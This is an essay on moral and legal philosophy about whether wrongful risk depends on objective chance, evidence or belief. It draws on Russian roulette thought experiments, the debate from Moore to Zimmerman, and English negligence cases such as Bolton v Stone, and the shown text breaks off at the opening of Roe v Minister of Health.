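# Whose probability defines a wrongful risk: objective chance, evidence and reasonable belief

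## The question: three kinds of probability and three kinds of wrong

A person imposes a risk on someone by giving them some probability of being harmed. Drivers do this on every journey and surgeons in every operation. Many moral philosophers hold that imposing a risk can wrong the person exposed to it even if no injury follows, but they disagree about what "probability" means here. It can mean a chance that exists whatever anyone thinks, the support that a body of evidence gives to a prediction, or somebody's degree of belief. In everyday cases the three probabilities are usually close, so nobody has to choose between them.

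The three kinds of probability can differ sharply with a six-chamber revolver. *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen 2022) describes a woman who enters her sleeping housemate's room, plays one round of Russian roulette on her, fires no bullet and never plays again. Four variations on that story change what the gun holds and what people know about it. In all four, the shooter spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger once, the hammer falls on an empty chamber, and the housemate sleeps through it and never finds out.

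1. *Live Round.* The gun holds one live round, and the shooter knows it.
2. *Blank.* The shooter reasonably believes that the gun holds one live round. The cartridge is in fact a blank, of a kind that could not injure anyone even at this distance.
3. *Thought Empty.* The shooter has checked the gun and reasonably believes it empty. Somebody has since slipped in one live round.
4. *Predictor.* Everything is as in Live Round, except that an onlooker can predict perfectly where the cylinder will stop, and so knows that no shot will come.

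Who was at risk, and how large was the risk? In Live Round, the obvious answer is that the sleeper faced a one-in-six risk. In Blank, nothing in the gun could have hurt him, yet the shooter had every reason to think she was doing exactly what the shooter in Live Round did. In Thought Empty, he lay in front of a loaded revolver, but the shooter had good reason to think it harmless. In Predictor, it is hard to see how an onlooker's knowledge could make the sleeper safer, since it changes nothing about the gun. But an onlooker who said the risk was one in six would be saying something her own knowledge gave her reason not to believe.

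### What "one in six" can mean

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) lists five technical uses of the word "risk", among them the unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its expectation value (the probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be). Professional risk analysts mostly use the word to mean the expectation value. In the revolver cases, the threatened harm is always the same gunshot wound, so the size of the risk varies only with the probability.

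According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), philosophers use three main concepts of probability: a physical concept, an evidential one, and one that measures an agent's confidence.

Objective chance is a physical probability that doesn't depend on what anyone believes or has evidence for. Radioactive decay is the usual example. A radium atom has a roughly 0.0004 probability of decaying within a year, and on this view it would have that probability even if no physicist had ever lived. Objective chances can change with time. If spinning a revolver's cylinder has a one in six chance of lining up the live round, that chance drops to 0 once the cylinder has stopped on an empty chamber, even though the shooter has learned nothing.

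One way to read objective probability is as relative frequency, the share of cases in a given group, or reference class, in which the outcome occurs. Burri (2022) gives an example in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*. Suppose people in one country walk their dogs for 365 million hours a year, and 365 serious accidents result. An hour's walk then carries a one-in-a-million probability of serious harm, even if nobody ever collected the statistics. The probability depends on which reference class is used. Walks with Pit Bulls near schools would presumably yield another figure, and each of those walks also belongs to the class of all dog walks.

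Evidential probability is the degree to which a stated body of evidence supports a claim, whether or not anyone believes it to that degree. Philosophers write it P(h | e), the probability of hypothesis h given evidence e. Timothy Williamson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes it from objective chance and actual degree of belief using the example of a proposed law of nature. The law may be improbable on present evidence even though its objective chance of being true is 1, and present evidence may count strongly against it even though everyone is irrationally certain of it.

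Credence is a person's actual degree of belief, from 0 to 1. One traditional way to measure it is by betting. A shooter whose credence that the gun will fire is 1/6 would regard one dollar as a fair price for a ticket that pays six dollars if it does. Credences can be foolish. A shooter who feels lucky may put the probability of a shot at one in a hundred, though feeling lucky changes neither the gun nor her evidence about it.

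For the first three revolver cases the numbers come out as follows.

| | Objective chance of a shot that injures | Relative frequency | Evidential probability, on the shooter's evidence | Shooter's credence, if reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live Round | 1/6 at the spin, if spins have chances between 0 and 1 at all | 1/6 among spun revolvers with one live round | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 among revolvers holding such blanks; just under 1/6 among revolvers holding what looks like a live round | just under 1/6 | about 1/6 |
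| Thought Empty | as in Live Round | 1/6 among spun revolvers with one live round; near 0 among revolvers that a careful person has checked | near 0 | near 0 |

The evidential probability of injury is the probability, on the evidence, that a live round is in the gun, multiplied by 1/6. If the shooter in Blank has evidence that makes it 99 per cent likely that her cartridge is live, the result is 0.99 × 1/6, or 0.165, which is "just under" 1/6. If one careful check in a thousand misses a round, the figure for Thought Empty is 0.001 × 1/6, about one in 6,000, which is "near" zero. Whether the shooter may treat that as zero is a separate question. Hansson imagines that he has opened a revolver, checked it and concluded that it is empty, and that somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. He thinks it reasonable to refuse and to start talking of probabilities, because his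 belief that the gun is empty was safe enough to rely on when tidying a drawer but is not safe enough when his life is at stake.

In Predictor, the evidential probability is 1/6 on the shooter's evidence and 0 on the onlooker's, while the sleeper has no evidence. Neither the shooter nor the onlooker has made a mistake, because an evidential probability is always relative to some evidence.

### Three senses of "wrong"

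The moral philosopher Derek Parfit drew a parallel distinction in *On What Matters* (2011), for people who must act without knowing all the relevant facts. His definitions, which The Philosophers' Magazine's *not knowing everything that matters* quotes and criticises, build on an "ordinary sense" of wrong that he left undefined:

- An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts.
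- It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true.
- It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent's actual beliefs about those facts were true.

The magazine's example is a man who snatches a baby's candy and throws it in the dirt for fun, not knowing that it contains a deadly poison. He has saved a life given the facts, but committed a petty cruelty given his beliefs. Another man reads "POISONOUS TO INFANTS" on the candy but fails to infer that it would harm the baby, and lets the baby eat it. His act is wrong given his evidence but not given what he believes.

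Objective chance pairs naturally with fact-relative wrong, evidential probability with evidence-relative wrong, and credence with belief-relative wrong. Blank fits this pairing. The objective chance of injury was 0 and the gun was in fact harmless, but the shooter's act was wrong relative to both her evidence and her beliefs. The shooter who feels lucky also fits, since her act is a more serious wrong relative to her evidence than relative to her beliefs.

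Live Round does not fit so well. The morally relevant facts might include the objective chance of one in six, in which case the act is wrong in the fact-relative sense. But they might also include where the cylinder was going to stop. Somebody who knew that would know that pulling the trigger would injure no one, so the act no longer seems wrong in that sense. Burri takes the second view. She writes that risky activities are not in general a topic for objective morality, because what makes them risky is largely our uncertainty about whether harm will follow. Anyone who counts chances among the facts, and gives them weight alongside outcomes, will disagree. In Thought Empty, likewise, either the sleeper's one-in-six chance of being shot was a fact that made the act wrong, or the only fact that mattered was that the gun clicked harmlessly.

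A second mismatch concerns the word "available". The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes what would be wrong given the evidence available from what would be wrong given the evidence available *to her*. If the onlooker's knowledge counts as available, the same act in Predictor can be wrong in one sense but not the other.

It is also unclear what it means for a belief in a probability to be true. Parfit's evidence- and belief-relative tests ask whether an act would be wrong if certain beliefs were true. A credence of 1/6 cannot be true or false, though the belief that there is an objective chance of 1/6 can, and so can the belief that the gun holds one live round and has just been spun. Using the first belief in the tests brings objective chances into definitions that seemed able to do without them. Using the second avoids this but leaves open why it is wrong, in the ordinary sense, to fire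 such a gun once. Burri avoids the problem by defining the relevant probability as the credence that a conscientious and statistically well-versed reasoner would have given the evidence.

If these are different senses of "wrong," two people who argue over Blank may both be right, one about the facts and the other about the evidence. The Philosophers' Magazine also considers the view that "wrong" has a single sense and speakers only vary what they hold as given. It objects that we can't say what someone ought to do "given only" that she made a promise, because that depends on whether she made it freely, and every further fact raises the same question. The article ends without endorsing a solution.

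### Wronging, harming and blame

To wrong a person is to breach a duty owed to him, or in other words, to violate one of his rights. On the standard counterfactual definition, which Bowen uses, an event harms someone if it leaves him worse off, all things considered, than he would have been without it. A falling tree can harm a man without wronging him, and so can a victim who justifiably fights back when he attacks her. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeper appears to wrong him without harming him if the gun doesn't fire and he never finds out.

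Some philosophers reply that exposure to risk is itself a kind of harm. Bowen's main argument against them compares two victims, one facing a 0.5 probability of an electric shock and the other a 0.25 probability of the same shock. Suppose the shock is a harm of 100 and the exposure is a harm in proportion to its probability, 50 for the first victim and 25 for the second. If both shocks occur, the first victim has suffered 150 and the second 125, which seems absurd because they have been through the same thing. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein answers that the harm of the risk disappears into the harm of the outcome once the outcome occurs. But then the shock makes the first victim worse off by 50 and the second by 75, and Bowen finds it no easier to believe that the same shock does different amounts of damage. He also considers the reply that the "actual" risk must have been 1 whenever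 the harm occurred. By the same reasoning, the actual risk was 0 whenever the harm did not occur, so the sleeper in Live Round was never at risk. Bowen can still say that the person exposed to the higher probability suffers the greater wrong.

Blameworthiness concerns the agent, and it tends to follow what she believed and what she should have noticed. The shooter in Blank deserves as much blame as the shooter in Live Round. The shooter in Thought Empty deserves little, perhaps only what is due to someone who points even a checked gun at a sleeping man. That leaves room for dispute over Blank. Someone who thinks that the shooter there wronged nobody can attribute the whole of our indignation to her character and her readiness to kill. Someone who thinks that she did wrong the sleeper has to explain what he, in particular, could complain of when nothing in the room could have injured him.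 (The philosopher Thomas Rowe later built an objection to several theories of risk on a blank cartridge.)

All four cases are designed to involve pure risk, which never leads to the harm it threatens and is unknown to the person exposed. Bowen notes that a housemate who learned of the game might lie awake, buy a lock or move out. Those harms would explain a complaint without any theory of probability, and a bullet wound would explain one even more easily. Without such harms, any remaining wrong must come from the exposure or from the shooter's attitude, and a theory of wrongful risk must specify which kind of probability made it an exposure. The answer also affects when defensive force is permissible. Bowen points out that on most theories this depends on the harm the force averts, so a bystander who knocks the shooter down in Live Round needs an account of what he was preventing.

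### Determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace famously illustrated it by imagining an intelligence that knew every force and position at one instant and could calculate the whole future from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes the thesis from predictability and from fatalism, the view that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. Tiny differences in starting conditions can make events in a deterministic world impossible for humans to predict, and some events in a world without determinism could be easy to predict. So the onlooker's success in Predictor does not by itself prove that the laws had fixed the result beforehand. It is not known whether determinism is true. On the interpretation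 of quantum mechanics that most physicists learned in the twentieth century, the theory gives only probabilities for radioactive decay, but David Bohm's 1952 version and the many-worlds interpretation are both deterministic.

Determinism poses a problem for theories of risk. If it is true, then on one common view every event that happens had an objective chance of 1 and every event that does not happen had a chance of 0. In Live Round, the push of the shooter's thumb, the friction in the gun and the laws of motion already settled that an empty chamber would stop under the hammer. The chance of injury was then 0, as in Blank, and anyone who thinks that the live round endangered the sleeper and the blank did not must explain the difference by something other than objective chance. Randomness at the atomic level would not obviously solve the problem, because even if radium decays by chance,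 the thumb's push may still all but settle where a steel cylinder stops. From 1995, the legal philosopher Stephen Perry developed the problem into an argument about whether risk can be a harm.

Not everyone accepts the step from determinism to chances of 0 and 1. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume, who take laws of nature to be summaries of the patterns in events, can allow statistical laws alongside deterministic ones. A spun revolver with one live round might then have a 1/6 "deterministic chance" of firing, meaning an objective chance strictly between 0 and 1 in a world where the outcome was already fixed. Relative frequencies can also lie between 0 and 1 under determinism, since about a sixth of such revolvers would still fire. The same is true of evidential probabilities and credences for anyone who cannot do Laplace's calculation.

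Determinism also complicates the distinction between judging a risk *ex ante*, before the outcome is known, and *ex post*, after it is known. Bowen relies on this distinction to maintain that there is still a risk from the viewpoint of a person who knows all the circumstances in advance. He concedes in a note that in a deterministic world such a person could work out the outcome, and so would already have the *ex post* view. He responds by imagining someone who is only *reasonably* informed, which makes the size of the risk depend on how much information it is reasonable to have.

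## 1912 to 2014: whether duty follows the facts or the evidence

Philosophers had argued for decades about whether duty depends on the facts or on somebody's evidence before they applied the question to risky acts, and most of the positions on wrongful risk come from that older argument.

G. E. Moore gave the simplest answer in *Ethics* (1912). He held that an act is right if nothing else the agent could have done would have had better results, and wrong otherwise. On his view, only the actual results count, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them. Bertrand Russell had a more complicated theory that brought in probable results. Broad (1914) compared the two and called Moore's theory simpler but "at first sight, much more paradoxical".

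Suppose a driver races out of a side road without looking, meets nobody and gets home sooner. On Moore's view, he may well have done the right thing. Moore accepted such consequences and explained them by separating wrongness from blame. On this account, the driver deserves blame because he had reason to expect bad results, and people mistake this blameworthiness for wrongdoing. Moore would have to treat the shooter in Live Round the same way, since leaving the gun alone would not have spared her housemate any harm.

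### Ross changes his mind

W. D. Ross rejected Moore's view that only results matter, because he thought that promises and past injuries create duties of their own. But in *The Right and the Good* (1930) he agreed with Moore that duty depends on the facts. As Zimmerman (2007) recounts in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, Ross held that someone who has promised to return a borrowed book does his duty if it arrives, however carelessly he packed it, and fails if it doesn't, however careful he was. Ross admitted that this was "curious" and dealt with it much as Moore had, by saying that the careful sender acts morally better even when he fails to do his duty.

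Ross gave up this view nine years later. In *The General Nature of What Is Right*, a chapter of *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), he credited his change of mind to Prichard's lecture *Duty and Ignorance of Fact* (1932) and reproduced its argument at length because he found it conclusive.

Prichard began by saying that moral rules require us to bring things about, such as supporting our parents or giving someone a true belief. We can do this only indirectly, by making sounds or marks on paper or moving our limbs, and we never know that the result will follow. So if a duty depends on the actual result, nobody can ever know that he has any particular duty. Nor can anyone do his duty because it is his duty, since he would have to know that it was. On this view, a person could also have been obliged to do something he believed was forbidden. Ross noticed that even then we could know moral rules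 in the form "if you can do this, you ought to", just as a geometer can know what is true of triangles without knowing that the figure in front of him is one. But nobody could know which duties he has here and now.

The most important example for risk is again a driver coming out of a side road. If duty follows the facts, he has a duty to slow down only if there is traffic on the main road. Before he gets there, he can at most think it likely that he has this duty. If the road turns out to be empty, he should conclude that he never had it. Prichard thought hardly anybody believes this. Slowing down is a kind of insurance for other people, and we think we can owe it to them even if it turns out to be unnecessary.

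An empty road also shows that breaching a duty is different from wronging someone. A driver who failed to slow down would have breached the duty Prichard describes, but there was nobody on the road for him to wrong. Prichard's argument could therefore be right about duty without settling whether the sleeper in Blank is wronged.

What, then, does the duty depend on? Prichard's answer was the driver's own opinion about how likely traffic is. He denied that there are any "probabilities in nature". When we say that a man has probably fainted, we seem to be reporting a fact about him, but Prichard held that the fact consists in our own mind's being in a certain state. That rules out objective chance and leaves credence. Ross agreed, and distinguished three things that could make an act right:

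- It suits the actual circumstances.
- It suits the circumstances as the agent takes them to be.
- The agent thinks that it suits the circumstances as he takes them to be.

Someone who is mistaken about the facts may choose an act that suits the circumstances he imagines but not the real ones. If his mistake is moral, the act he thinks suitable may not suit even the circumstances he imagines. Ross concluded that our duty is to do what we think suitable, because we can always do that and know that it is right in this sense.

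In Parfit's later terms, Ross's list includes a fact-relative sense and a belief-relative sense but no evidence-relative sense. Ross considered using the judgement of a better-informed person as the standard, but rejected it because he thought it unreasonable for someone to act on information he doesn't have. But a person can also have the information and misread it, like the shooter who feels lucky. Ross required only that such a person consider the matter as fully as time allows before acting.

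Zimmerman thinks this is where Ross and Prichard went wrong. He argues that it is reasonable for the driver to slow down because the probabilities favour it, whether or not the driver thinks they do. The probabilities depend on the evidence available to the driver, so they may differ from one person to another without being a matter of opinion. He also finds the consequences of making duty depend on belief unacceptable. A vile act would be right if the agent believed it most suitable, and a person who believed nothing was suitable would have no duties. There would be little point in conscientiously trying to find out what one's duty is.

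Ross also took from Prichard the idea that a person can't be obliged to move his hand, only to set himself to move it, since he may have become paralysed without knowing it. Ross concluded that nobody can have a claim to have his life saved by someone else, and that the most anyone can claim is the other person's exertion. Zimmerman replies that we don't have complete control over our exertions either, since they depend, for example, on our having been born. If partial control is enough for obligation, he argues, we can be obliged to move hands and flip switches too. But he ends up with a similar view of what other people can claim from us.

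### Thomson's stove

Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a fact-relative "ought" in *Imposing Risks* (1986). She imagined turning on her stove and causing her neighbour's death through an accident that nobody could have foreseen. She claimed that she ought not to have caused the death and that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove.

In *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006), Zimmerman argues that it can't be true both that she ought not to have caused her neighbour's death and that she was permitted to turn on the stove. Both claims sound right, because causing a neighbour's death seems a clear example of something we ought not to do, and turning on a stove is something we may do every day. He keeps the claim about the stove and concludes that it is false that she ought not to have caused the death.

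Some philosophers hold that when the woman turned on the stove and caused the death, she performed a single act under two descriptions. In that case Thomson's claims make the same act both permissible and impermissible. Others count two acts, but this doesn't help much, because the woman could have avoided causing the death only by leaving the stove off. If she ought to have avoided causing the death, it seems that she ought to have left the stove off, and then turning it on was not permissible.

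One could keep both claims by saying that "ought" depends on the facts and "permissible" on the evidence. But someone deciding whether to turn on a stove would then have two standards that can conflict, and would still need to know which to follow. John Oberdiek, who later developed an evidence-relative theory of risk, also criticised Thomson's position.

### An option known not to be best

In the stove case the agent has no idea what is about to happen, so a defender of the fact-relative view can say, as Moore would, that she did wrong but has an excellent excuse. In 1991 Frank Jackson described a case in which this reply doesn't work. In his version, which Mason quotes in *Objectivism and Prospectivism about Rightness*, a physician called Jill is treating a patient, John, for a minor but not trivial skin complaint and can choose from three drugs. One will relieve the complaint without curing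 it completely. Of the other two, one will cure John and the other will kill him, and Jill can't tell which is which.

Littlejohn, in *Critical Notice Living with Uncertainty*, a review of Zimmerman's 2008 book, gives values to the outcomes in a case of this kind. In the table, drug B is the safe one. The last column shows the sum of each value times its probability, so the figure for drug A is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25.

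| | If A cures and C kills | If C cures and A kills | Expected value, at 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | +50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug B | +40 | +40 | +40 |
| Drug C | −100 | +50 | −25 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Drug B has by far the highest expected value. If p is the probability that A is the cure, giving A is worth 50p − 100(1 − p), which is more than 40 only if p is above 14/15, or about 93 per cent. Yet Jill knows that in both possible cases another drug would do John more good than B.

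The miners case, which Derek Parfit credited to Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), has the same structure. In a common version, flood water is approaching ten miners who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers consider the two equally likely. If the rescuers block the correct shaft, all ten miners live, and if they block the wrong one, all ten die. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and one miner drowns. Blocking a shaft saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain. The rescuers should therefore block neither, though they know that blocking one of the shafts would save everybody.

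The argument against the fact-relative view goes as follows for Jill:

1. Jill knows that B is not the best drug she could give.
2. If she ought always to do what is in fact best, then she knows that giving B is wrong.
3. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong overall.
4. A conscientious person in Jill's place would give B.
5. So it isn't true that Jill ought always to do what is in fact best.

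Moore's distinction between wrongness and blame doesn't answer this. People who do wrong through ignorance can say they thought they were doing the right thing. Jill can't say that, because she knows B is second best even though she doesn't know which drug cures.

Adding objective chances to the facts doesn't solve the problem here either, because the chemistry of the drugs already settles which of them would kill John, just as the miners are already in one shaft or the other. The probability of one half describes what Jill's evidence supports (and, if she is sensible, her credence), but she ought to act on it. So at least some of the probabilities that determine what we ought to do are not objective chances.

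### What defenders of the facts reply

Peter Graham's *In Defense of Objectivism about Moral Obligation* (2010) argues that a conscientious person can knowingly do wrong. Some wrongs are much worse than others, and a conscientious person cares about how serious a wrong is as well as about whether she commits one. She may therefore do something she knows is a small wrong to avoid the risk of a grave one.

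The values in the table illustrate this if we measure how serious a wrong is by how far the result falls short of the best one available. Giving B always falls short by 10. Giving A falls short by 0 or 150 with equal probability, so its expected shortfall is 75, and Jill should give B. Whenever we measure wrongs this way, the act with the smallest expected shortfall also has the highest expected value, because in each possible situation we subtract every option's value from the same best result. Graham's side can therefore give the same practical advice as its opponents.

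But the two sides still disagree about who has done wrong. On the fact-relative view, a doctor who gives B commits a minor wrong, while a doctor who guesses and happens to pick the cure does nothing wrong. Most people would say the reverse, which Graham could attribute to our views about blame. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (2021), he reviewed the arguments on both sides and again defended the fact-relative view, though only tentatively.

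Littlejohn considers another reply, based on conditional obligation. He imagines advising a student who would do best to go to law school but who he knows won't apply. He can in good conscience tell her to choose a highly ranked philosophy programme, because that is the best of the things she is willing to do. Similarly, perhaps Jill's real obligation is to give the drug that cures, and she ought to give B only on the condition that she doesn't know which drug that is. The cases differ because the student won't go to law school, whereas Jill is willing to give the cure and could pick up the right bottle. Littlejohn finds it hard to see what a principled version of this reply would look like.

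He is more successful in turning the argument against views based on evidence. Suppose that without treatment your patient will feel very ill for a few days (−100), and that drug B will make her feel much better (+40). Your statistics professor offers you two more drugs, one that cures quickly (+80) and one that kills slowly (−200). He will tell you which is which if you can solve a problem. Of a stock of widgets, 40 per cent come from Alphatown, where 3 per cent are defective, and 60 per cent come from Betaville, where 6 per cent are defective. What is the probability that a defective widget came from Betaville? If you get it wrong, he will flip a mental coin to decide whether to tell you the truth. You answer 75 per cent, and he says that drug A is the cure.

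Littlejohn leaves the arithmetic to his readers. Defective widgets from Betaville make up 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036 of the stock, and those from Alphatown 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012, so the probability that a defective widget came from Betaville is 0.036/0.048, or exactly 75 per cent. Your evidence therefore settles that drug A cures, and giving it is worth 80, against 40 for drug B. But Littlejohn thinks somebody who is bad at mathematics would be crazy to give A. If q is the probability that your answer was right, giving A is worth 80q − 60(1 − q) = 140q − 60, which is more than 40 only if q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. A doctor who is less confident than that in her arithmetic should give B, even though a perfect reasoner with the same evidence would give A.

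Zimmerman might count the doctor's unreliability at arithmetic as part of her evidence. Littlejohn answers that many of us have little evidence about how well we handle such problems, only more or less confidence. If duty depended on confidence, an overconfident doctor ought to gamble with her patient's life. People can misjudge their evidence as well as the facts, which weakens the argument from guidance, the argument that a duty must be something the agent can use in deciding what to do. Even Prichard conceded that someone may be unable to tell whether he thinks a benefit likely enough to create a duty. Still, Jill can use her evidence to choose a drug, but not a fact she has no way of finding out.

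### Advice from people who know more

Thomson's best-known argument for a fact-relative "ought" is about advice. She wrote in *Imposing Risks* that when someone asks her for moral advice, she takes it that she must find out what is the case, not only what he believes. Ross had seen the appeal of the fact-relative view even as he abandoned it. He noted that when we face a difficult decision, we want to know which act will have certain results, not which act we think will have them.

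Littlejohn applies the argument to the drug case. An adviser who knows that A is the cure tells the doctor, "You should give drug A," and seems to be right. But before the adviser spoke, the doctor would also have seemed right to say, "I should give drug B."

Prichard had already answered arguments of this type. He thought that when we try to persuade someone to vote differently by telling him how the candidates will behave, we are trying to change his opinion of the facts so that voting the other way becomes his duty, though we may seem to be telling him that he is wrong about his duty. In modern terms, advice is new evidence. If Jill is 95 per cent sure that her adviser is right, giving A is worth 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 100 = 42.5, and she ought to switch. At 90 per cent, it is worth only 35, and she ought to stay with B.

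But that doesn't cover Littlejohn's case of an adviser who knows that the doctor will ignore her because the neighbourhood has so many bad advisers. Her advice may barely change what it is reasonable for the doctor to believe. Yet she still seems to speak truly, and to disagree with the doctor, when she says that the doctor should give A. An evidence-relative theory needs to explain this. Perhaps she is only saying which drug would be best, or is using "should" relative to her own information.

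### One "ought" or several

If "ought" has several senses, as Russell, Parfit and many others have held, the dispute may be verbal. The adviser would be right about what ought to be done given the facts, and the doctor would be right about what ought to be done given the evidence.

Zimmerman objects that Jill is asking just one question. If we tell her that she objectively ought to do one thing and subjectively ought to do another, she will still want to know which to do. The reply that she should act on the evidence-relative "ought" is trivial if its "should" is also merely evidence-relative. To avoid this, the "should" must mean that the evidence-relative standard is the one that governs what she does, which is the point in dispute.

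In *Knowledge of Objective "Oughts"* (2021), Daniel Muñoz and Jack Spencer argue against a compromise on which the fact-relative "ought" has greater authority whenever we know what it requires. They rely on a monotonicity principle: if you ought to do something, and doing it entails doing something less specific, you ought to do the less specific thing too. In the fact-relative sense, the rescuers in the miners case ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in. Doing that entails blocking a shaft, so the rescuers know that, in this sense, they ought to block a shaft. This is awkward for the compromise, because acting on that knowledge would risk ten lives.

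Another possibility is that "ought" has one meaning but is always relative to some body of information. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane defend such a view in *Ifs and Oughts* (2010), starting from a paradox about the miners. If they are in shaft A, we ought to block A. If they are in shaft B, we ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that we ought to block one of the shafts, but we have already agreed that we ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane reject the inference. "If they are in shaft A" adds to the information we are reasoning from, and a conclusion that holds with the added information needn't hold without it. This explains how the sentences fit together, and does so better than the claim that "ought" changes its meaning partway through, but it doesn't settle whose information counts when somebody accuses Jill of wronging her patient.

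### Zimmerman's prospective view

Zimmerman once leaned towards Moore and Thomson, but cases like Jill's changed his mind. He now holds that an act is obligatory overall if and only if it offers the agent a better prospect of doing what suits her situation than any alternative. He developed this prospective view in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) and defended it again in *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* (2014). The act with the best prospect is the one that is most reasonable given the risks the agent faces on her evidence. It need not be the act most likely to turn out best, since drug B offers Jill the best prospect even though it has no probability of turning out best.

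Littlejohn explains that in Zimmerman's 2008 book, the evidence includes evidence about what is valuable. Zimmerman ranks acts by "expectable" value, which takes account of how probable each outcome is and how much it is probably worth. Littlejohn worries about people with terrible values, such as a father who refuses his daughter a vaccine because he thinks she should run a greater risk of disease as a deterrent to sex before marriage. If the father's moral outlook helps determine what counts as best on his evidence, Zimmerman may have to say that the father does what he ought to do.

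Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, treats uncertainty about the facts differently from uncertainty about morality. He describes a woman baking a cake for a fundraiser who reaches for an unmarked bottle. She is pretty sure it holds sweetener, but it could be some arsenic that she thinks she threw out. Weatherson says it would be seriously wrong of her to use it, even though it does hold sweetener. But he doesn't think that someone who is almost sure that eating meat is permissible, and is correct, does anything wrong by eating a steak. Suppose it were always wrong to take an option that might be wrong when a definitely permissible one was available. Anyone who knew this, and was sure that eating vegetables was permissible, could work out from her uncertainty about the steak that eating it was wrong. She could then no longer coherently remain uncertain, which Weatherson thinks is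 absurd. Someone can accept his argument and still hold that duty depends on evidence about the facts.

Zimmerman extends the prospective view to rights through the correlativity thesis, which holds that one person has a right that another do something if and only if the other owes it to her to do it. If I owe you only the act that gives me the best prospect of returning your book, then you have a right only to that act, not to the book's arrival. Your interest in getting the book back explains why returning it would be the most suitable thing for me to do, but what you can claim from me also depends on my abilities and my evidence.

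Zimmerman adapts Jackson's doctor case to argue that rights depend on risk. A doctor is driving to her patient and knows that one route takes 30 minutes. Of two other routes, one takes 25 minutes and the other two hours, but she doesn't know which is which. Choosing between them at random gives an average of 72.5 minutes, so she ought to take the 30-minute route. Instead she tosses a coin, happens to pick the 25-minute route, and arrives five minutes sooner than she would have by the 30-minute route. Zimmerman thinks the patient could reasonably be very angry if he found out, because she wronged him by gambling. A defender of the fact-relative view will say that this anger is about her recklessness and that the patient has no complaint of his own. So the case doesn't prove that he had a right against the gamble, but it shows that such a right would give him a complaint of his own even though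 the gamble got him help sooner.

Phillip Montague, whom Zimmerman quotes, rejects rights against risk. He holds that someone who makes it probable that she will reveal what is in your diary violates your rights only if she actually reveals it. Zimmerman thinks that if we had rights against both harm and risk, the corresponding duties would conflict too often. Whenever only one method of repaying a debt would work but another looked more likely to work, the debtor would have a duty to use the first method and a duty not to use it.

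Zimmerman therefore gives up rights against harm itself but keeps rights against being exposed to risks of harm. Littlejohn points out that this seems to imply that people who harm others owe them compensation only if what they did was risky from their own point of view. Thomson's neighbour would have died without anyone breaching a duty to her, and her family could not demand compensation from the person who turned on the stove for violating the neighbour's rights.

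## Courts and jurors since 1951: foresight, hindsight and lost chances

English law would also leave the family of Thomson's neighbour without compensation. To win damages for negligence, a claimant has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her harm. Someone who turns on a stove and sets off an accident that nobody could have foreseen has taken reasonable care. Judges decide whether a defendant took reasonable care by asking what a reasonable person would have foreseen at the time. They decide whether the failure caused the harm by asking what happened and what would have happened without that failure. Both issues involve a probability of harm, but judges use different evidence for each.

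### A cricket ball in the road

On 9 August 1947, a cricket ball hit Bessie Stone as she stood outside her house in Cheetham Hill, Manchester. The batsman had driven it nearly 100 yards, over a fence whose top was about 17 feet above the pitch. She sued the members of the cricket club, and in *Bolton v Stone* (1951) the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, decided against her.

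Nobody disputed the facts. The club had played there since about 1864, and the road was built in 1910. Two members of more than 30 years' standing said the hit was altogether exceptional for that ground. A neighbour who lived closer to the pitch remembered five or six balls reaching his house or yard in the previous few years, though he was vague about the number. Lord Porter, one of the five judges, thought the evidence proved that six balls had gone into the road in 38 years.

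Stone argued that a single ball in the road was enough to warn the club that another might follow and hurt someone. Lord Porter accepted that the club knew this could happen. But if a mere possibility of injury were enough for liability, he said, nobody could safely drive a car or fly an aeroplane. Injury had to be probable enough for a reasonable man to anticipate it. The trial judge had found that a reasonable man would not have anticipated injury here, and Lord Porter could not call that finding unwarranted.

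Six balls in 38 years is about one every six years. The rate of injuries also depends on how often such a ball hits someone. If one in a hundred struck a passer-by, the club could expect to injure somebody about once in 630 years. Lord Porter did no such calculation and named no probability above which the club would have had to act.

The judges relied on what the club knew. Its members knew about the earlier balls, so the judges didn't have to decide what else the members should have found out. The dispute was over how probable an injury had to be before the members were negligent in ignoring it. Because the club knew the frequency, that frequency was also its best evidence, so we can't tell from the case whether the breach depended on the relative frequency or on the evidential probability.

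The case is also unusual. *Six and out?*, published half a century later, points out that the club had no liability insurance, contrary to the usual practice, and that the judges thought playing cricket was important. The judges also stressed that the facts were unusual, which left room for a different result against an insured club. In 1966 the Privy Council added in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, an Australian appeal, that a reasonable person ignores a small but real risk only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. So even on the club's own evidence, the probability of injury alone doesn't settle whether the club was negligent.

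### A crack that nobody could see

In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal considered a danger that the defendants had not known about. On 13 October 1947, two men went into a hospital in Chesterfield for minor operations. The anaesthetist injected each man's spine with an anaesthetic that came in sealed glass ampoules. Both men were permanently paralysed from the waist down.

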